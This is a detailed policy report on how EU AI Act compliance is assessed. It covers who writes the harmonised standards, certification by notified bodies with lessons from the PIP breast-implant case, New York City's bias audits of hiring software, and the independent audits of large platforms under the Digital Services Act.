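Critics object to leaving such decisions to private organisations. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that much of its real rule-making would take place in standardisation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2023 that the EU's product-safety system was meant to leave only technical decisions to standards bodies and keep political ones with the EU institutions, but that the AI Act in effect hands over political decisions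 too. The European consumer organisation BEUC proposed in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law should bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

The European Commission (2025) conceded that fundamental rights might look like a new challenge for product-safety standards. But it said that its request called for expertise in the subject and that far more rights organisations were taking part than in the standards for other products. It has also stressed that standards bodies do not make the final decision, because it reviews each standard before citing it.

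Both sides are partly right. The Commission can reject a standard that falls below the Act's requirements, but it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of one that meets them. Where the Act requires only that something be "appropriate", many different standards could meet the requirement, so the drafters would still choose among them.

EN 18286 concerns procedures, so it contains fewer of these choices than the standards on data, risk or accuracy will. One example is whether a provider must consult the people its system affects, which is a question of rights as much as of management. The drafters put their detailed advice on this in a non-binding annex.

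### Who sits on the committee

The other complaint is that companies dominate JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 54 company representatives and 24 consultancy representatives among the committee's 143 members, or 55% in total. Civil society made up 9% (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission cites a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The Commission says it shows that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check them.

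The two claims contradict each other less than they seem to. Industry has 78 of the 143 members (55%) if the 24 consultants are counted as industry, and 54 (38%) if they are counted as independent. Much therefore depends on who pays the consultants, which the committee does not publish. Under its code of conduct, participants need prior consent to reveal who else took part or whom they represent, at least when that information is not in the official minutes. The Commission says it doesn't know the experts' affiliations either, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each one.

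A headcount is also a crude measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that developed EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to fund their participation. ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process. A large technology company can more easily spare an engineer for several years of meetings.

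### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It relied partly on the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In her letter opening the inquiry, Anjinho noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about AI systems as well as technical ones.

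The Commission rejected most of these demands in its reply of February 2026. It argued that industry has the necessary technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It said that applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude the companies that build AI systems. It also saw no overriding public interest in releasing drafts and minutes, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Releasing them, it argued, would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards.

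The argument about expertise is a good reason to let companies take part, since a committee without AI developers would probably write standards that nobody could apply. But the committee could keep every industry expert and still publish a list of their names, employers and clients, so the need for expertise doesn't justify hiding which companies take part. Commercial interests are a better reason for withholding drafts than for withholding such a list.

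In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. By the Commission's own reasoning about legal effect, EN 18286 has been one of these standards since October 2026. Anyone who wants to read the final text should therefore be able to request it from the Commission, even though standards bodies sell copies.

Anjinho was not satisfied with the reply on transparency. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and participant lists. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies.

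The European Ombudsman ended her inquiry without finding maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for writing such important rules should be transparent. The headline of her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reflects this concern.

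The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act. If the Commission presses CEN and CENELEC for more openness, it will be too late for EN 18286, but it could still affect the standards on risk, data and accuracy, which are in development.

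## Certification by notified bodies: medical devices and biometrics

Some high-risk AI systems need a certificate from a notified body before the provider can sell them. Until standards for Articles 8 to 15 exist, the Act requires outside assessment for every high-risk biometric system. Medical devices have gone through a similar procedure since the 1990s. Their history suggests that certification will be slow and can fail when the notified body sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show.

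### Which systems need outside assessment

Annex III's entry on biometrics covers remote identification (for example, recognising people on street cameras), sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. Under Article 43, providers of such systems can avoid a notified body only by fully applying the relevant standards or specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

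| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the standards or specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric system | A notified body |
| Other biometric system for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | The market surveillance authority, acting as notified body |
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever the product law requires |
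| Any other Annex III system, such as hiring or credit software | The provider |

A company whose software screens job applicants will therefore face less outside scrutiny before sale than one whose software infers shoppers' moods. The authority that approves a system for the police also supervises it afterwards, so it may have to admit its own mistake.

For products, the AI requirements become part of the assessment that the product law already requires. A maker of software that finds tumours in scans would deal with one notified body for both laws. If a system falls under both a product law and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

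Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the manufacturer may do this only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. No manufacturer can do that yet. But under the same article, manufacturers do not have to choose outside assessment only because a product contains high-risk AI. The two rules are hard to reconcile, and a manufacturer would have good reason to ask its authority which one prevails if the standards are still missing in August 2028.

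### The procedure in Annex VII

The EU AI Act's *Annex VII* sets out what a provider and a notified body have to do. A company that sells emotion recognition software to shops would go through these steps:

1. The company applies for approval of its quality management system. It lists every AI system the procedures cover, supplies the documentation, and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another body.
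2. The notified body judges the quality management system against Article 17 and sends the company a decision with reasons.
3. The company makes a second application, for the software itself. The notified body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate by remote connection.
4. The notified body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
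5. If all other reasonable means have failed to settle whether the software complies, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.
6. The notified body issues a certificate or refuses with detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the company must retrain the software before it applies again.
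7. After approval, the notified body audits the company periodically to check that it still follows its procedures. It can visit the premises and test the software again.
8. The company reports any planned change that could affect compliance or the software's purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

Steps 3 and 4 add the most to a self-assessment. A provider that tested its system on only 100 people from a minority group may not realise how little the result proves. A statistician at the notified body could ask for the sample size, reject the test and run a larger one. The notified body can run the finished software on new images and count the errors, without examining the inside of the model.

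The notified body still has no pass mark, so it must decide for itself whether 68% accuracy is "appropriate" for reading shoppers' emotions, and another body might decide differently. A provider may normally choose any notified body designated for its kind of system, so it could look for a lenient one. The provider also pays the body that assesses it, which is a problem in other kinds of audit too.

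### The rules for designating notified bodies

A member state must designate a body under the AI Act for particular kinds of system. In 2026, the European Union added to the Act Annex XIV, a list of 22 codes that describe these kinds of system.

| Codes | What they describe | Number of codes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | 11 | AIP 0111, medical devices |
| AIB | The kind of biometric system | 3 | AIB 0203, emotion recognition |
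| AIH | The technology | 8 | AIH 0204, machine learning on images and video |

A body that wants to assess software like EmoTorch would apply for AIB 0203 and AIH 0204. Neither knowledge of video analysis alone nor experience with emotion recognition from voices would be enough. The codes are less precise for newer technology, so two bodies with the same code could have very different skills. All generative AI shares one code, and another covers every emerging technology without a code of its own, including AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision.

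The 2026 amendments are also meant to speed up designation. A body that applies under both the AI Act and a product law can submit a single application and go through one assessment, provided the product law has such a procedure. The regulation names the two laws on medical devices and laboratory tests as examples. A body that already works under several product laws needs to apply only once for the AI Act.

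Bodies that already assess products can also assess the AI in them before being designated under the AI Act, provided that the authorities have already checked their independence and competence against certain paragraphs of Article 31. These bodies must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

It is not entirely clear what happens after that date. The binding article sets only a deadline for applying, but under the explanatory recital the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end on about the same day. If the recital is right, a body that applies on the last day would have to stop assessing AI until it was designated. Manufacturers would need it most during that period, because the AI rules for products start to apply on 2 August 2028, six months after the deadline. Courts give more weight to articles than to recitals, but a careful body would still apply well before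 the deadline.

The interim power does not cover biometric systems that fall only under Annex III. Their providers need a fully designated body, or a public authority acting as one, by 2 December 2027.

### When the AI Office is responsible

Article 75(1e) sets a special rule for some systems that the AI Office supervises directly. These are systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with several exceptions, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies.

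The rule will probably matter mostly for biometrics, because Annex I products are among the exceptions for systems built on a company's own model. It would cover, for example, emotion recognition software that a large AI company builds on its own model. The company would apply to the Commission and pay the notified body directly. The Commission could take the task away from a notified body that did it badly. If the Commission also chooses the body, as it presumably does, the largest AI companies could not look for a lenient one.

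### How many bodies are ready

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states had designated under the AI Act by late 2026, but there were earlier signs of delay. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in 2025, it listed delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

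Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Notified Bodies* likewise warns of a bottleneck and advises companies to prepare early. Nemko, a certification company, benefits if customers come early, but the official documents support its main point.

### What medical devices show about capacity

Medical devices offer the best evidence on how quickly a system of notified bodies can grow. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced older rules in 2021 and required notified bodies to obtain a new designation. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies (2026), counts 18 designated bodies in 2020 and 42 in 2023. By early 2026 there were 53, including those designated only for laboratory tests, according to the European Commission (2026).

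Applications have continued to far outnumber certificates. The *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* gives figures for February 2025, and *EU MDR Notified Body Capacity Crisis 2026-2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the Commission's figures for October.

| Under the MDR | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications so far | 28,489 | 33,175 |
| Certificates so far | 12,177 | 17,549 |
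| Difference | 16,312 | 15,626 |

The difference overstates the queue somewhat because it includes refusals (650 by February 2025). The bodies issued 5,372 certificates in those eight months, or about 670 a month. At that rate, they would need almost two years to process the remaining 15,626 applications, even if no new ones arrived.

Capacity also seems to have stopped growing. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that the number of certificates issued by Team-NB members rose from 5,727 to 11,292 in 2024 and to 16,453 in 2025. If these are running totals, as they appear to be, members issued about 5,600 certificates in 2024 and 5,200 in 2025. The number of notified bodies is a poor guide to capacity. Of the 41 members surveyed, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each by the end of 2025, while half had issued 68 or fewer. New notified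 bodies for AI may take years to handle many cases.

A manufacturer typically waits more than a year. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises what the notified bodies told the Commission in 2025 about the average time from contract to certificate:

| Certificate | Most common answer | Second most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system only | 13 to 18 months (51% of bodies) | 6 to 12 months (36%) |
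| Quality management system and product | 13 to 18 months (60%) | 19 to 24 months (29%) |

Manufacturers cause part of this delay. By the notified bodies' own account, the file is with the manufacturer for 58% of the time. The most common reason for refusing an application was that it was incomplete (39%), followed by the device being outside the body's designation (26%). Refusals over designation could be common for AI too, because a provider will have to match its system to the right combination of codes.

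The EU has since set time limits for medical devices. The consultancy I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update* lists 30 days for the contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the documentation and 20 for the decision, a total of 260 days, or about eight and a half months. If the limits count only the time a file spends with the notified body, they may not change much, because that time, at 42% of an 18-month procedure, is already less than eight months.

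If biometric systems also took 13 months to certify, a provider would need to have signed a contract by early November 2026 to have a certificate by 2 December 2027. Emotion recognition software may be quicker to assess than a pacemaker, since there is no clinical trial or factory to review. But the first assessments under a new law are usually slow, and the notified body will have few standards to work with.

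AI medical devices could wait longer for certification than biometric systems. Their makers need the same notified bodies as other device makers, and those bodies will have to examine data sets and models on top of their present work. The notified bodies will also compete for machine learning specialists with the companies whose products they assess.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed at PIP

Fast certification is only useful if the certificate is reliable. The best-known failure of a notified body concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold breast implants around the world. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe how PIP's managers began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel around 2000 to save money. The Medical Devices Directive, the law at the time, required outside assessment,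 and PIP hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland to do it.

Under the directive, the notified body had to inspect the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design file, and then check that the manufacturer followed the quality system. It did not have to test the finished implants. TÜV Rheinland assessed PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance and passed every assessment. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, TÜV never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records.

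PIP also worked hard to deceive its auditors, keeping its purchases of industrial silicone out of the books and falsifying invoices for medical gel. The French authorities received a tip in 2009 and uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. They could not find out which gel theirs contained without surgery, because PIP had used the two kinds at random.

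### The Schmitt judgment and the French cases

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that a look at PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release, summarises the answer:

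- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or examine business records.
- If there is evidence that a device may break the rules, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.
- The purpose of the notified body's work is to protect patients, but national law determines when patients can claim damages from it.

A notified body that examines neither devices nor records will rarely come across such evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think announced inspections alone would be very unlikely to uncover a fraud like PIP's. They add that certification is not designed to detect fraud and depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules.

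The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because she had not shown that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud. French courts disagreed with each other about the same audits. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Toulon court held TÜV liable again in 2017, in a case with more than 20,000 victims.

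Later French judgments relied on comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant production. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff, in a case involving more than 13,000 women. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, addressed the same discrepancy in *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023). The gel volumes the auditors could see were too small for PIP's production, and in 2004 they were zero, which was reason enough for an unannounced visit.

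Individual payments have since grown. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports an average of €16,555 for 13 women. TÜV Rheinland emphasises in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the appeal courts had reached very different decisions and that France's highest court had dismissed some claimants' appeals. However, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac explain in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) that the highest court again held in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or targeted inspections.

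### Could the same thing happen with AI?

An AI provider could deceive a notified body in a similar way, by submitting a carefully tested model for certification and selling customers a cheaper one that makes more mistakes. If the documents were consistent with each other, an auditor who read nothing else would not detect the substitution.

Annex VII lets notified bodies do more than read documents. Most importantly, they have access to the data and must run their own tests when the provider's are unsatisfactory. After certification, however, further tests are optional, and Annex VII neither mentions nor forbids unannounced visits. The MDR, as adopted in 2017, requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, so AI in medical devices will have a safeguard that biometric systems under Annex VII may lack.

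Auditors could also apply the arithmetic from the French cases. If a provider reports a test on 50,000 faces, its records should show where 50,000 pictures came from and when the software processed them. If the records account for only 5,000, the notified body has the kind of evidence that would oblige it to investigate under the reasoning in *Schmitt*.

An auditor can compare a customer's copy of the software with the certified version in seconds, whereas the implants had to be cut open. The comparison is harder when the software runs on the provider's own servers, because the provider can replace the certified model overnight and restore it before an announced visit.

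### How much outside assessment there should be

Testing companies want notified bodies to assess more systems, and would earn fees from each additional assessment. The TÜV Association, which represents TÜV Rheinland and similar companies, has called for independent assessment of high-risk AI in general. Some rights groups, which have no such income at stake, also want more independent assessment. They argue that providers have a strong incentive to judge their own systems leniently, and that the people those systems harm have no say in the assessment. But these groups may expect more than assessors can deliver on questions like fairness, where the criteria are disputed.

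Industry generally prefers internal control because it saves fees and months of waiting. In *Recital 125* of the EU AI Act, the drafters gave a different reason for limiting outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". They cited the experience of existing certifiers in product safety and the different nature of the risks involved. These certifiers know more about products such as lifts than about risks such as discrimination. The EU institutions also have an interest in limiting outside assessment, since critics would blame them if products were delayed while waiting for it.

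The figures for medical devices support the drafters on timing. The MDR's 52 notified bodies were issuing about 8,000 certificates a year in 2025, or roughly 155 each. If 5,000 Annex III systems needed a certificate and ten bodies assessed them at the same pace, the work would take more than three years. It would probably take even longer, because new bodies start slowly.

The case for a permanent exemption is weaker. Notified bodies have little reason to recruit experts on hiring software if its providers don't need certification from them, so the shortage of expertise could last as long as the exemption does. Extending the certification requirement gradually, with several years' notice, would give notified bodies a reason to recruit.

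The PIP case does not settle whether outside assessment works better than internal control. The fraud went on for years despite outside assessment, but a company that falsifies invoices is unlikely to have reported itself under internal control. Outside assessment probably helps most with honest providers that make mistakes, such as testing too few people from a minority. Such mistakes are likely to be far more common than fraud, and a notified body can find them without a surprise visit.

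If the Commission uses its power to extend outside assessment, hiring and public benefits would be sensible places to start. Unlike a lift breakdown, which people usually notice, a software mistake is rarely apparent to a rejected applicant, so complaints are unlikely to reveal what the provider's own assessment missed.

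## Audits required by law: hiring software in New York and large platforms in the EU

The AI Act's rules for hiring software do not apply until December 2027, and they will not require an outside assessment. New York City has required independent audits of such software since 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws have produced public audit reports. But the audited companies have had so much influence over what auditors examine and which criteria they use that a favourable report is weak evidence of compliance.

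### What New York's law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using it.

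The employer is responsible for the audit, whereas the AI Act puts most duties on the provider. The software's vendor can still commission an audit and offer it to customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the software moves forward. The impact ratio then compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

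impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women. For software that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

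Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 can keep using the software, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not settle whether discrimination occurred.

### What the impact ratio misses

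The impact ratio does not account for whether applicants are suitable. The hiring program that wrongly rejected 30% of suitable women and 10% of suitable men accepted 35 suitable women, 45 suitable men and 80 unsuitable people. If 45 of those 80 were women, the program accepted 80 women and 80 men. With 500 applicants of each sex, both selection rates would be 16% and the impact ratio would be 1.00. A New York audit would show no disparity between the sexes, even though the program rejected suitable women three times as often as suitable men.

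Another weakness of the version for scores is that employers set their own cut-offs, so the audited figure may not match how they use the software, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

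Auditors may also combine data from several employers, even those hiring for different kinds of job. For example, the same software might select 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for an office job, and 80 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job. Combined, it selects 100 of 200 applicants from each group, a ratio of 1.00, although the ratio for the office job alone is 0.40. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

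### Few audits, and an unknown number of breaches

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and candidate notices from 391 employers in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any errors. They counted 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

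It would be natural to conclude that the other 373 employers were breaking the law, but the evidence does not show this. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it in a way the law does not cover, because the city's rules apply only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the software's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

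An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 50%, the interview 30% and references 20% needs an audit, but an employer that uses identical software and gives the score and the interview 40% each does not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the researchers could not either.

An employer might also have been waiting for an auditor, sent its notices by email or put the audit on an obscure page. Or it might have read the results and decided not to publish them, which would be a breach. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures could differ for employers such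 as restaurants and warehouses.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several of the auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit can be in a company's interest, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit, while the fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

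### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits by 11 auditors, covering the period up to early November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because an audit usually contains many ratios, and a single low ratio places it in the 53%.

A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked information on the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the software selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If those 50 were all women and the software rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 45 / 150 = 30% and the ratio 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95 / 150 = 63% and the ratio about 1.27. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere between these two values, even though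 the published ratio is 0.90.

Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the unlikely worst case where all the missing applicants belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would be 28%. The city forbids auditors to fill the gaps by estimating people's race or sex, as the researchers did with EmoTorch's pictures. This keeps wrong labels out of the audit, but the effect of the missing data remains uncertain.

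When an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use test data. The city requires only an explanation of where the test data came from. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In at least one of them, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit did not measure the software at all. Random scores will usually look fair to every group, however the software treats real applicants.

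In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because every group is compared with the most selected one. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, even some for which most applicants' demographic data were missing. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor gave a failing result.

Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult in practice in New York because the employer hires the auditor, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data. A similar problem arises when the companies that build the most capable AI models decide what outside evaluators may see.

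### How the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in findings published in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had found one problem in the audits posted by 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

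The difference is too large to be explained by minor differences in interpretation, although a potential problem is not a proven breach. According to the Comptroller, the officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department also depended on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time told the City Council that it had not received a significant number of complaints. The lost calls may be one reason. Another is that applicants seldom know why they were rejected. Mayuga also acknowledged that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law.

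The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised to train its staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, is now the department's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies in April to review their compliance.

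By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm recommends that companies list their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the department must divide its attention between those and hiring audits. It is unclear whether the city has yet fined anyone under Local Law 144.

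### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The DSA is the EU's law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. They must assess the systemic risks they create, for instance through the software that chooses which posts people see (Article 34), and reduce those risks (Article 35). They must also pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year and publish the report (Article 37). Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about the data that platforms publish about themselves had led to calls for outside verification.

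Most of the big platforms hired a Big Four accounting firm for their audits. In the first round, published in late 2024, EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X chose FTI Consulting, which is not one of the four.

The European Commission's detailed rules require "reasonable assurance", which in auditing means a high but not absolute level of confidence. The auditor has to gather enough evidence to conclude that the platform complies. Under the weaker standard of limited assurance, used in some other audits, the auditor only has to report finding nothing to suggest that the platform doesn't comply.

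In the first round, 18 of the 19 services received adverse or qualified opinions, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff in Compact. An adverse opinion means that the service failed to comply, while a qualified one means that it complied except on certain points, so the combined count is a poor measure of how serious the failures were. Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports and concluded in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the majority revealed few substantive breaches.

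The second round covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors issued more negative opinions on content moderation (how platforms deal with illegal or prohibited posts) than on any other area. KPMG is a useful source for these counts, but it sells such audits and so has an interest in presenting them as worthwhile.

### Skipped duties and borrowed criteria

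Holznagel found that auditors had left out some of the most important duties. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, including the duty to assess systemic risks. They said this was because the Commission was already investigating and might have evidence they lacked. The DSA contains no such exception, and an investigation is a good reason to look harder. FTI audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened proceedings on them, and reported that it had seen no evidence of a robust and effective process.

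The criteria were another weakness, because the DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" that somebody has to define before an auditor can check compliance. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation and left the definitions to Meta. Facebook defined "timely" as handling a complaint within 72 hours. It also had to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and set the threshold at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block within the country concerned.

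An auditor who accepts those definitions without question is checking only whether Facebook follows its own policy, not whether the definitions are right. The same would be true of an auditor of hiring software who accepted the provider's own limit for wrongful rejections.

Holznagel also criticises the testing as too limited. For one duty, EY inspected a single report of illegal content on Facebook and confirmed that the sender had received an automatic receipt. One receipt seems too little to support a high level of confidence about millions of reports. The auditors could have sent many reports themselves and measured what happened. FTI was somewhat more ambitious, using readability tests to judge whether X's terms were in plain language.

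Recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos, received the least scrutiny. EY compared the documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system with what YouTube tells the public about it. But EY warned in its report that algorithms may be biased or imprecise, and added that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on their design, operation and monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. The warning is fair, but a reader would want the auditors to investigate whether the algorithms are biased or imprecise.

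The Commission's rules are partly to blame, because they require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has reasonable doubts and allow auditors to use the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel argues that the rules cannot excuse the auditors, since the DSA requires them to assess compliance with the law itself.

### Why DSA audits matter for the AI Act

Some AI systems, such as a chatbot inside a social network, are part of a very large platform or search engine, and some may themselves qualify as one. Recital 32 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments, risk reduction measures and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems. The AI Office can still investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

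The arrangement spares companies from explaining the same risks twice. But if the auditor gives no assurance on algorithms, officials who start with the audit report will learn little about the AI. They will have only the platform's own risk assessment and the auditor's opinion on how the platform produced it.

Recital 32 also allows officials to use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Anyone can read the published audit report, but the confidential evidence behind it might not reach the officials enforcing the AI Act. They can ask the DSA officials to coordinate with them, or use their own powers to request the evidence again, which takes time.

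### Who controls the audit

The table compares the two laws with the AI Act's rules for hiring software.

| | Local Law 144 | DSA | AI Act, hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the rules apply? | The employer | The Commission, from user numbers | The provider, subject to checks by authorities |
| Who pays for the assessment? | The employer or vendor | The platform | The provider |
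| Who sets the criteria? | The city, but without a pass mark | The auditor, often using the platform's definitions | The provider, until standards exist |
| Who checks the result? | The city | The Commission and national authorities | Market surveillance authorities |

The DSA is clearly better than New York's law on scope. KPMG (2025) lists 17 platforms and two search engines that the Commission designated in 2023 and that had to report in the first round. If one had published no audit, anyone could have seen it was late. Wright and colleagues recommend that hiring laws define their scope by the software's purpose, so that employers can't avoid the law by adjusting how much weight they give a score.

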